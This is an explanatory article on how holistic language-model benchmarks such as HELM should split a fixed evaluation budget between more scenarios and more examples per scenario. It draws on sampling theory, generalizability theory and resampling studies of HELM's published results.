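# Breadth of scenarios or number of examples: what makes a holistic language-model benchmark trustworthy

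## What a holistic benchmark samples, and who argued for breadth

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed scoring method, so that different models can be compared on the same work. Through much of the 2010s, a benchmark in language research meant one dataset and one score, such as accuracy on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Collections such as GLUE and SuperGLUE came next, followed by far larger ones such as BIG-bench, which has more than 200 datasets. Benchmarks grew because the models changed. A language model takes in text and produces text, so the same model can answer medical exam questions, summarise a news story or classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a score on any one of these tasks describes it poorly. A holistic benchmark tests many kinds of use at once.

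Every answer requires a paid call to the model, so benchmark builders with a fixed budget can spend it on more kinds of task, which is breadth, or on more questions of each kind. Much of the research on that choice uses Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released in November 2022, as its test case. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept HELM's code and leaderboards available since June 1, 2026, but nobody adds new evaluations.

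### How HELM is put together

The basic unit of a holistic benchmark is the scenario, which is one way someone might use a model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario by its task (such as answering questions or summarising), its domain (the genre of the text, who wrote it and when) and its language. Examples include answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English and detecting toxic tweets from Egypt in Arabic. HELM tested neither, and describing scenarios this way makes those gaps easy to see.

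In practice, a scenario consists of one or more datasets. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, spans 57 subjects, of which HELM used five: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Each subject is a subscenario, a dataset inside the larger scenario. Each subscenario contains examples, and an example is a single test question with its reference answer. In one MMLU anatomy example, the model has to pick the term for the body's ability to keep its normal state from four choices (anabolism, catabolism, tolerance, homeostasis). HELM took at most 1,000 examples from each dataset.

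For most scenarios, the HELM team gave the model up to five solved questions as demonstrations of the task, and used the same demonstrations for every example in the scenario. Because the choice of demonstrations can affect the result, the team ran everything three times with different ones. The choice usually made little difference, and for 24 of 28 models the median gap between the best and worst of the three runs was under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the median gap was 0.173 on one scenario, in which models answer real Google queries with the help of a Wikipedia passage. OpenAI's davinci, the original GPT-3, scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 there with the three sets of demonstrations. A benchmark therefore samples prompts as well as scenarios and examples, and HELM's sample of three sets is small.

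HELM measured accuracy on its core scenarios and, where possible, six other properties: calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to typos and similar disturbances, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

The first release had 42 scenarios. Sixteen were core scenarios, and the other 26 were targeted tests of a particular skill or risk, such as reasoning or writing disinformation. The team evaluated 30 models from 12 organisations in 4,939 runs, each of which tested one model on all or part of one scenario. The runs took 17.4 million calls, $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones. Fees and GPU time were spread very unevenly across models, with AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo alone accounting for $10,926 and the open model BLOOM for 4,200 GPU hours. These 2022 figures are a poor guide to what the same evaluation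 would cost today, but they explain why researchers began to study how to divide an evaluation budget.

### From scores to one ranking

Scores from different scenarios do not share a scale. Some count exact matches, others measure how far the words of an answer overlap with a reference, and search tasks have measures of their own. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, the announcement of a slimmer successor, concede that a plain average is easy to understand but call averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". They prefer the mean win rate. For each scenario, take the share of the other models that a given model beats, then average those shares over the scenarios:

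mean win rate of model m = average over scenarios of (number of other models that m beats ÷ number of other models)

When a scenario has several subscenarios, HELM averages their scores and compares models on that average. A single MMLU subject therefore influences the ranking much less than a dataset that makes up a whole scenario.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023), an IBM Research study that used HELM's published results, gives a small example in which three models are scored on three scenarios. Higher scores are better.

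| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Win rate on each | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.17 |

On scenario 1, model A loses to B and beats C, so it beats half of its rivals and gets 0.5. On scenario 3, it beats both and gets 1. A and B tie over the three scenarios.

Without C, B beats A on two of the three scenarios and leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding C, which is worse than A on every scenario, pulls A level with B even though A's and B's answers stay the same. A second model just like C would put A ahead, 0.78 to 0.67. Perlitz and colleagues found this effect in HELM's own results, where the top two models swapped places depending on whether a weaker one, Cohere Medium, was in the comparison. Companies often release a model in several sizes, and the smaller versions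 tend to lose to the larger one on every scenario, much as C loses to A.

Liang and colleagues, who created HELM, acknowledge that one cannot interpret a mean win rate in isolation, because it depends on which other models are in the set. A plain average would have kept B ahead in the example, 10.67 to 10, but averaging makes sense there only because all the scores are on one scale. At least one later leaderboard from the same group, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports a mean score.

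Liang and colleagues were wary of any single ranking. They reported win rates, with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 coming first by winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy, but they left reducing the results to one number to future work. They doubted that any one formula could reflect everyone's values, though they accepted that single numbers are useful, as GDP is. The HELM leaderboard nonetheless ordered models by mean win rate over the 16 core scenarios, and later researchers tested that ordering.

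### The case for coverage

HELM supports its preference for many scenarios with a scheme for deciding what a benchmark should contain and a survey of what earlier testing left out.

Liang and colleagues first wrote down the space of possible uses and then chose from it, whereas earlier collections listed datasets. For tasks, they started from the subject tracks of ACL 2022, a leading conference on language processing. They dropped tasks that did not suit English, text-only models and those that ordinary users never meet directly, such as parsing sentences into grammatical parts. This left question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, to which they added a varied set of text classification tasks to represent the many less common uses.

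They could not test every combination of task and domain, so they aimed to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately. They admit that this can miss interactions between them, such as how well a model detects toxicity in text by members of marginalised groups. One of their stated principles was to keep the set of scenarios minimal, because evaluations cost money and more results are harder to read.

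An explicit taxonomy of uses also shows which ones a benchmark leaves out. *Language Models are Changing AI*, the short public account of HELM by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, presents this as the difference from SuperGLUE or BIG-bench, because a list of datasets alone doesn't show readers what is missing. The HELM paper has a section on its own gaps, which include clinical, financial, educational and customer-service text, languages other than English, and newer uses such as writing advertising copy. Some gaps, such as text by elderly writers, were there because hardly any datasets existed.

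The HELM team checked which of the 16 core scenarios each model had already been tested on, counting any published result obtained under any conditions. The average was 17.9%, or fewer than three scenarios per model. HELM raised it to 96.0%, with technical faults accounting for the rest. The earlier figure was low partly because HELM chose several core scenarios on which nobody had tested any of these models, and a more conventional list would have produced a higher one. Other findings from the survey do not depend on the list. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common, and the team could find no public results for several commercial models. Across 33 earlier evaluations, researchers used 405 datasets, but they had not run the same ones on the same models.

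This is an argument about validity, or whether a benchmark measures what its builders say it measures. A test that claims to assess language models in general but contains only science questions has a validity problem, however well the questions are written. In HELM, the overall leader, text-davinci-002, was also the most accurate model on all nine question-answering scenarios, so a benchmark made only of those would have consistently ranked it first. Yet on one classification task, deciding which papers belong in a systematic review, it scored 40.8% where several other models reached 97.5%. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 35.0%, while a sibling model trained on computer code scored 52.1%. These results show that a narrow test can mislead about other uses. The HELM team did not try to measure how much the overall ranking would move if they had picked 16 other scenarios, and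 these results don't establish it.

### Reliability, and what HELM reported about examples

A benchmark's ranking of models is reliable to the degree that it stays the same when the benchmark's builders make their arbitrary choices again at random. They could have drawn another 1,000 questions from the same exam, picked another summarisation dataset, or used other demonstrations in the prompt. A reliable ranking may still be invalid. For example, a hundred thousand anatomy questions would rank models very consistently but reveal almost nothing about how well they summarise the news.

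The HELM paper discusses the number of examples only briefly. Its section on what is missing covers scenarios, metrics, targeted evaluations, models and ways of prompting, but not how many examples each scenario should have. Liang and colleagues acknowledge under limitations that they lack uniform evidence that their measurements are reliable. They used three sets of demonstrations because of cost, and 1,000 examples instead of full test sets, and they warn that both settings "may render some of our claims statistically insignificant". They encourage others to work on the problem. Elsewhere they mention in passing that the numbers of examples and runs affect statistical validity and reliability, and they suggest in a footnote that a broad evaluation could help researchers find smaller ones that still distinguish between models.

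The HELM team's stated worry was that 1,000 examples might be too few. They did not claim that breadth makes a ranking more stable, or that a benchmark can safely use fewer examples.

Perlitz and colleagues at IBM made that claim a year later. They resampled HELM's scenarios and examples at random and found that a different choice of scenarios would quite likely have changed the ranking, the scores and the top model. The overall ranking and scores would have stayed nearly the same with different examples, though the top model could have changed. They concluded that builders who need to shrink a benchmark should cut examples before scenarios.

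The two positions need different evidence, although both concern HELM and both favour many scenarios. Proof that 100 examples per scenario are enough would not affect the Stanford argument that a benchmark should represent how people use models. Nor would a perfect map of those uses show that the order of two neighbouring models on the leaderboard is reliable. The projects do overlap in practice. The HELM software later adopted a ranking procedure from the IBM group that needs less computation, and the framework's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists the IBM paper among those that used the framework.

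### The question in exact form

Two statistical tools recur in work on reliability. The first is rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the same models. The IBM group used a common version, Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in different orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one test gives the order A, B, C and another gives B, A, C, two pairs match and one doesn't, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders.

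The second tool is the bootstrap, which estimates how much the ranking depends on the particular scenarios chosen for HELM. A researcher draws 16 scenarios at random from the existing 16, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. On average, a draw leaves out between five and six of the original scenarios. The researcher repeats the draw many times, recomputes the ranking each time, and measures how much it varies. This approximates rebuilding HELM many times with newly chosen scenarios, which would be impractical. The same procedure works for examples within a scenario.

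When applied to scenarios, the method assumes that the 16 are something like a random sample from a larger stock of equally suitable ones. That assumption is open to dispute, because HELM's builders chose their scenarios deliberately to cover a map of possible ones. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge the assumption but think it mild, since other choices would clearly have been reasonable, such as paraphrasing instead of summarisation. They accept that redrawing the set at random would make less sense if it covered every known capability or followed from a theory.

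With a fixed number of calls, adding scenarios means running fewer examples of each. For example, if each scenario has one dataset and every example runs with three sets of demonstrations, 48,000 calls per model are enough for 16 scenarios of 1,000 examples each, 80 scenarios of 200, or 160 of 100. HELM averaged about 580,000 calls per model, partly because the team also tested altered copies of the examples, with typos or changes of dialect, and because search tasks need a separate call for each passage. A count of calls also leaves out human labour. Adding a hundred examples from an existing dataset takes almost no work, but adding a scenario requires somebody to find or build a dataset and write the code to run it.

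The best division of a fixed number of model calls between scenarios and examples is the one that leaves the benchmark's conclusion least likely to change when its builders draw both again. That division depends on which conclusion the reader wants. Perlitz and colleagues distinguish the full ranking of the models, which model is best, and each model's quality as expressed by its score. A benchmark can be dependable for one of these and useless for another. For example, thirty models form 435 pairs, so if a redraw swaps only the top two, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is still above 0.99, even though a different model is now ranked best.

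## What sampling theory predicts

People mostly use a benchmark to decide which of two models is better, and by how much. They look at the gap between the models' average scores, which would have been somewhat different if the builders had chosen other scenarios or examples. Sampling theory, the statistics behind opinion polls, gives the likely size of that variation before anyone runs a model.

### The error in a lead

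Model A's true lead over model B in a scenario is how much higher A's average score would be than B's if both answered every possible question of that kind. The true lead varies between scenarios. For example, A may be 12 points ahead at summarising and 4 points behind at mathematics. The reader wants the average true lead over all the scenarios that the builders might have chosen. The standard deviation of the true lead around that average is τ (tau, unrelated here to Kendall's tau).

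Nobody can ask every possible question, so each scenario has n examples, and both models answer all of them. With right-or-wrong scoring, the difference on one example is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. These differences scatter around the scenario's true lead with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), and the average of n of them has a variance of σ²/n. The measured lead in one scenario therefore contains two independent errors. The scenario may suit A unusually well, which has a variance of τ², and so may the examples, which has a variance of σ²/n. Variances of independent errors add, and averaging over S scenarios divides the total by S:

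variance of A's average lead = τ²/S + σ²/(S × n)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the lead measured on the benchmark and the true lead. About 95% of the time, the true lead lies within two standard errors of the measured one. Adding scenarios reduces both terms of the variance, while adding examples per scenario reduces only the second.

The table uses illustrative values, τ = 0.08 and σ = 0.6, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point.

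| Scenarios | Examples in each | Total examples | τ²/S | σ²/(S × n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 0.00040 | 0.00225 | 0.051 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.00040 | 0.00023 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00002 | 0.0206 |
| 16 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.00040 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 160 | 100 | 16,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.00640 | 0.00002 | 0.080 |

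Going from 1,000 examples per scenario to 100 cuts the number of calls by 90% and raises the standard error by about a fifth. Going beyond 1,000 barely lowers the standard error, because with 16 scenarios it cannot fall below 0.02. Spreading the same 16,000 examples over 160 scenarios gives a standard error ten times smaller than drawing them all from one. But ten examples per scenario is too few, because the second term is then the larger one and the standard error passes 0.05.

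The table's σ of 0.6 is on the high side, which makes extra examples look more useful than they normally are. It describes two models of similar accuracy where exactly one is right on about 36% of the examples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found that σ² is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. That product is never above 0.25, so σ is usually 0.5 or less.

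There is less evidence about τ. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four small models a reading-comprehension test in 12 languages, which one can treat as 12 scenarios. The gap between Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B ranged from 9 points in one model's favor in German to almost 13 in the other's favor in Spanish. Its standard deviation across the languages was about 7 points, while the standard error within any one language was about 2 points or less. A τ of 0.08 is therefore plausible for a pair like this, but τ varies from pair to pair.

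The formula applies to average scores, whereas the HELM leaderboard used mean win rates. Mean win rates have the same two sources of error, but changing the examples affects them only in scenarios where two models score closely enough to swap places.

### Whether the scenarios are a sample

The first term, τ²/S, belongs in the formula only if the scenarios represent a wider range of uses. If a company wants a model for three jobs and tests it on exactly those three, the term drops out because the jobs were not drawn by chance. All the remaining uncertainty comes from the examples.

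For a reader who cares only about HELM's 16 core scenarios, the standard error in the illustration is 0.0047 with 1,000 examples per scenario and 0.015 with 100. Cutting the examples makes the error about three times larger, whereas it grew by a fifth when the aim was to generalise to other scenarios. Whether 100 examples are enough can therefore depend on whether the reader wants to generalise.

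The same choice arises for the examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to evaluation statistics from Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, because the aim is to measure a skill. Wang mentions the exception of a driving-theory test that uses a published list of questions. The goal there is to know that list, and the only noise left comes from the model answering differently on different runs.

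Both ideas come from psychometrics. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory for tests of people. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the essay question and the examiner. The question and the examiner are called facets of the measurement. A G-study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how reliable the marks would be with more questions or examiners. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that applies the theory to language models as graders, is mainly about how far a score generalises to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. A facet that the researcher holds fixed no longer counts as error. In a benchmark, the model takes the pupil's place, and scenarios and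 examples are the facets.

Most real benchmarks fall between the two extremes. Suppose the wider range consists of T equally important scenarios and the benchmark includes S of them. Survey statisticians then multiply the first term by (1 − S/T). With 16 of 32 scenarios, the term halves and the lowest possible standard error falls from 0.02 to 0.014. With all 32, it is zero. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested these predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from eight of the ten repositories with enough tasks, the score varied slightly less than with 40 tasks chosen at random, because each draw included nearly every repository. Predictions that ignored the correction were off by 25% to 35% on this benchmark.

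Choosing scenarios from a map of uses, as HELM does, can also shrink the first term. If a builder divides the possible uses into groups and takes scenarios from every group in proportion, only differences within groups contribute to the error, so the relevant τ is smaller than the spread across all uses. A careful taxonomy can therefore make a ranking more reliable as well as more representative. The size of the gain depends on how well the groups separate scenarios on which models behave differently, which can't be calculated from the formula.

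Sälevä and colleagues show that standard errors can be much larger when a benchmark's datasets are treated as a random sample instead of a fixed set. They reanalysed results from a benchmark of 61 datasets in 51 languages that tests how well models find names of people and places in text. With the datasets held fixed, nearly all the standard errors of the models' average scores were between 0.1 and 0.5 points. When they redrew the datasets at random, every standard error was at least 0.5 points, and many were much larger.

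They then averaged over only ten randomly chosen datasets at a time. The gap between the multilingual models Glot500 and mBERT fell from 42 standard errors to fewer than 4. Using a sixth as many datasets would by itself have reduced it to about 17, so most of the fall came from the models' relative performance varying between datasets. The gap between Glot500 and XLM-R, which were less than a point apart, fell from 2.4 standard errors to 1.2, a drop no larger than the smaller number of datasets would explain. The first term is large for some pairs of models and negligible for others.

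### Variance components from real leaderboards

The most direct recent application of generalizability theory to the question of breadth is *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The team analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, in areas including web browsing, scientific programming and customer service. The data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. Few models had run with every scaffold or on every benchmark, so the team estimated each source of variance by fitting one statistical model to all the data.

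The result is a reliability coefficient, which is the variance of the models' lasting differences divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It runs from 0, where the ranking is pure noise, to 1. Each benchmark here is treated as a scenario. The projected reliability of a general ranking was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over all nine.

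Hardy and colleagues also prove that spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks always raises reliability, as long as the models' relative performance varies at all between benchmarks. The proof assumes that a new benchmark takes no resources to set up and is about as informative as the existing ones.

The figures of 0.44 and 0.75 are projected from estimated variances, some of which are imprecise. For example, the standard deviation of models' benchmark-specific advantages was estimated at 0.52 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.80. At the low end of that interval, breadth would still help, but much less.

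Scaffolds were another source of error. Some models do better with one scaffold and some with another, and adding tasks cannot average out that difference when each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings within a single benchmark by at most 0.10.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same structure with judges in place of scenarios. When a language model grades other models' answers on a numerical scale, each judge favours some systems, and adding questions doesn't remove this bias. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, the highest reliability one judge could reach rose to 0.986, and one judge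 was enough. In the formula, this change of method made τ much smaller. A debate about only the number of scenarios or examples leaves out this possibility.

### When a new scenario has a price

Each new scenario takes human work to set up, so using a separate scenario for every example is impractical. If the total number of examples were the only limit, the best design would spread the 16,000 examples across 16,000 scenarios, for a standard error of 0.0048.

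Let F be the fixed cost of adding a scenario and c the cost of one example. A budget of B then pays for S = B/(F + c × n) scenarios. Putting this into the variance formula gives

variance = (τ² + σ²/n) × (F + c × n) / B

When one multiplies out the brackets, only two terms depend on n. One is τ² × c × n, which grows with n, and the other is σ² × F/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of examples per scenario:

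n* = (σ/τ) × √(F/c)

Suppose that setting up a scenario costs as much as running 100 examples. With the illustrative values, the optimal number of examples per scenario, n*, is 7.5 × 10 = 75. A budget worth 16,000 examples then covers 91 scenarios, and the standard error is about 0.011. With 1,000 examples per scenario, the same budget covers 14 or 15 scenarios, and the standard error is about 0.022. Using half or twice the optimal number of examples per scenario raises the standard error by only about 6%, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough.

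The formula for n* does not include the budget B, so a builder who receives more money should spend it on new scenarios and keep the number of examples per scenario the same. This holds only while suitable scenarios remain available at the same price.

On these values, HELM's limit of 1,000 examples would be the best choice if a scenario cost as much as about 17,800 examples. That is possible when people have to build a dataset from nothing and each model call is cheap. But c falls as more models are tested, because a builder sets up a scenario once and pays for each example again with every model. Testing four times as many models cuts c to a quarter and halves n*. Expensive examples also lower c, and some can be very expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated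 cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract.

To use these results, a builder needs estimates of σ and τ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot that varies the same things that will vary in real use, followed by a D-study to divide the computing budget between items, prompt wordings and repeated runs. For agent benchmarks, the variances from Hardy and colleagues can serve as a rough pilot. With a single scaffold, they imply that σ is about 2.7 times τ, compared with 7.5 times in the illustration. At that ratio, if setting up an agent benchmark cost as much as 100 tasks, it would be best to use about 27 tasks from each benchmark.

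### Scenarios that overlap

So far we have assumed that each new scenario adds independent evidence. Suppose instead that 10 of the 16 scenarios involve answering questions. A model that is unusually good at this will score above its overall level on all ten, and averaging won't remove the advantage.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two scenarios' departures from the overall lead. It must be a correlation of departures, because a model that is simply better everywhere will lead in every scenario, and there is no error in that. The sum of S correlated departures has a variance of S × τ² plus S × (S − 1) × ρ × τ², the second part coming from all the pairs. Dividing by S² turns the first term of the original formula into τ²/S × (1 + (S − 1) × ρ). The benchmark then has the precision, as far as the choice of scenarios goes, of a smaller number of independent ones:

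effective number of scenarios = S / (1 + (S − 1) × ρ)

With 16 scenarios and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 16 ÷ 4, or 4, and the lowest possible standard error doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. Growing the benchmark to 160 equally correlated scenarios raises the effective number only to 4.9, and its limit is 1/ρ, or 5. Sixteen uncorrelated scenarios would have an effective number of 16, more than three times that of the 160. The case for breadth therefore depends on how much real scenarios differ, which has to be measured.

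The same calculation applies one level down, to examples that share a source. Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of examples from each source and r is the correlation between examples from the same source. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent examples.

In the illustration, r is τ²/(τ² + σ²), or 0.017. Even though r is this small, 1,000 examples per scenario produce a design effect of over 18, so the 16,000 examples give about as much precision as 870 independent ones.

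Miller measured the effect on three existing tests with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. The standard error was 0.44 points when calculated without accounting for this. The clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between scores on the same passage, was 1.34 points, about three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times as large as the unclustered one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

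Qiu varied the number of sources directly. In GSM-Symbolic, each template produces many variants of a grade-school mathematics problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored one small mathematics model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one variant of each, but 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so testing a second variant added little information. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random. Using few sources therefore reduced precision severely on GSM-Symbolic but only mildly on SWE-bench Verified, and a benchmark builder could not have predicted this difference from the number of sources.

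### How many examples a given gap needs

Builders often start from the other end, with a gap that they want to be able to detect. The usual standard has two parts. If the models are equally good, the test should wrongly declare a difference at most 5% of the time. If the gap is real, the test should find it at least 80% of the time, which statisticians describe as 80% power. For one pool of independent examples that both models answer, Miller's formula reduces to

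n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% limit. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many examples.

| Gap to detect | Examples, σ = 0.6 | Examples, σ = 0.5 | Sampled scenarios of 100 examples, σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 280 | 200 | 8 |
| 5 points | 1,130 | 785 | 32 |
| 3 points | 3,140 | 2,180 | 88 |
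| 1 point | 28,000 | 19,600 | 785 |

The middle columns apply to a single task or to a fixed set of scenarios with the examples divided equally between them. The last column is for readers who want to generalise to other scenarios. With 16 sampled scenarios, the smallest gap that a test can detect at 80% power is 2.8 × 0.02, or 5.6 points, however many examples it uses. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 500 scenarios, even with unlimited examples. If τ is anywhere near 0.08, no benchmark of HELM's size can establish that one model is a point better than another in general, as opposed to on these tasks.

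Miller's worked example needs only 969 questions to detect a three-point gap, against 3,140 in the table, because it assumes a σ of 0.33. A value that low is possible when the evaluator can read off the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If the evaluator has to sample one answer per question, chance variation in the answers raises σ. Sampling each question several times reduces this variation. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated sampling is therefore a third way to use the budget, though it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions or scenarios.

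All these figures hold only if both models answer the same questions. Otherwise, one model may get an easier set. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to count as different when the comparison ignores which questions each got right, and by about 8 when it pairs their answers question by question. Pairing requires no extra testing, but the evaluator needs each model's result on every question, not just the averages.

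### When the samples are small

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, the bell curve. Averages of many independent scores follow it closely (the central limit theorem), but averages of a few may not. Cutting examples can therefore make the error bars inaccurate as well as wider.

The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), fails most clearly when a model gets all 20 questions in a test right. It then gives zero, as if 20 questions were enough to measure the model's accuracy exactly. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, runs from 84% to 100% in this case.

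Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to check how general the problem is. They generated 80,000 artificial test results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, from known true accuracies and counted how often various 95% intervals contained the true value. Intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often with fewer. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones, which start by treating every accuracy as equally likely, contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size. When the questions came in related groups, even the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends were too small, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups worked well. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe.

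A miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% is a modest error. A benchmark with 16 scenarios of 100 examples each has 1,600 examples in all, and its small number of scenarios is the greater weakness. An evaluator who estimates τ from the benchmark itself has only 16 values, and the standard correction for so few values raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.13.

With fewer sources still, the benchmark may contain too little information to estimate its own error. Qiu tested 95% bootstrap intervals that resampled whole sources. They contained the right score 85% of the time with ten GSM-Symbolic templates and 53% of the time with two SWE-bench repositories. With one repository they never did, because resampling always returned that same repository. Intervals that took the missing variance from other data, such as the published results of earlier systems, contained the right score 93% to 98% of the time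 on the same kinds of narrow test.

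## Resampling experiments on HELM's results

Sampling theory predicts that a benchmark like HELM gains much more from extra scenarios than from extra examples if models' relative performance varies between scenarios. Because HELM's results are public, Perlitz and colleagues could test this prediction by resampling them, without running any models.

### The data and the measure

The study used version 0.2.2 of the leaderboard, with 37 models, 16 core scenarios and about 65,000 examples. Half of the 40 subscenarios belong to two scenarios. RAFT, a collection of text classification tasks, has 11, and Civil Comments, a toxicity test divided by the group of people the comments mention, has nine. Most of the other scenarios consist of a single dataset.

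The team bootstrapped the 16 scenarios 1,000 times, comparing each result with the original, and then did the same for subscenarios and for examples. They also drew smaller samples, such as ten scenarios, to see how shrinking the benchmark would affect the results.

They express the outcome with a measure of their own, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR):

DIoR = lower end of the 95% confidence interval of f(s(c₀), s(c)), over random choices c

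Here c₀ is the choice HELM's builders made, such as their 16 scenarios, and c is a randomly drawn alternative. The function s turns a choice into a result, such as a ranking of the models, and f gives the similarity of two results on a scale from 0 to 1. A thousand redraws produce a thousand similarities, and DIoR is a value that nearly all of them exceed. Perlitz and colleagues chose the low end of the range because it is the least agreement they can be confident of. They count a DIoR of 0.95 or more as high reliability.

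The function f differs for each of the three things a reader may want to know:

- **Full ranking.** f is Kendall's tau between the two orders. A weighted version, which penalises mistakes near the top more heavily, showed similar trends.
- **Best model.** The team checked whether the top two models kept their order, and reported the share of redraws in which they swapped (the error rate). Because they wanted a result about leaders in general, they repeated the experiment five times, removing the top model each time.
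- **Model quality.** The comparison is between a model's mean win rate before and after the redraw.

DIoR is simpler than the variance components of generalizability theory, but it only describes how stable HELM is at its existing size or smaller. It does not divide the error into the parts needed to predict the reliability of a benchmark with 50 scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues concede that their approach is unconventional, but they think confidence intervals are more intuitive than variances, and anyone who has run a benchmark already has the data to calculate them.

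### A different set of scenarios

When the team redrew the scenarios, Kendall's tau between HELM's ranking and the new one was about 0.81. The 37 models form 666 pairs, so about 63 pairs changed order. The average model moved between 1.7 and 3.4 places, depending on how those changes are distributed.

Reliability fell steeply when the team drew fewer than 16 scenarios. They therefore advise against saving money by dropping datasets, the approach used for BIG-bench Lite.

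They also looked for scenarios that a builder could safely remove. The main candidates were those on which most models already scored highly, since an easy test may no longer separate good models from better ones. These scenarios were as reliable as the rest, and the team saw no reason to retire any of them. That result applies to the models of the time and could change with stronger ones.

### Whether to group datasets into scenarios

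Redrawing the 40 subscenarios also changed the conclusions considerably, though generally less than redrawing the 16 scenarios. This led the team to question why HELM groups its datasets into scenarios. If each dataset counted as a scenario, every pair of models would be compared 40 times instead of 16, without extra computation. In their analysis, this cut the error rate between neighbouring models at the top from 22% to 14%. Both figures come from redrawing the examples while keeping the datasets fixed, so the improvement is in robustness to the choice of examples.

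How datasets are grouped into scenarios can determine which model wins, even if the models' answers stay the same. Suppose one model wins on the first two of four datasets and another wins on the last two. The models tie if each dataset counts as one scenario, but the second leads two to one if the benchmark's builder combines the first two datasets into a single scenario.

The usual reason for grouping datasets into scenarios is to stop one skill from dominating the total. Perlitz and colleagues doubt that HELM's groups achieve this. They point out that its question-answering scenarios seem more alike than the MMLU subjects do, yet HELM counts those scenarios separately and all the MMLU subjects as one. They also tested whether model rankings correlate more strongly within a scenario than between scenarios, as they should if each scenario measures one skill. They found no such difference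 and concluded that validity does not require grouping.

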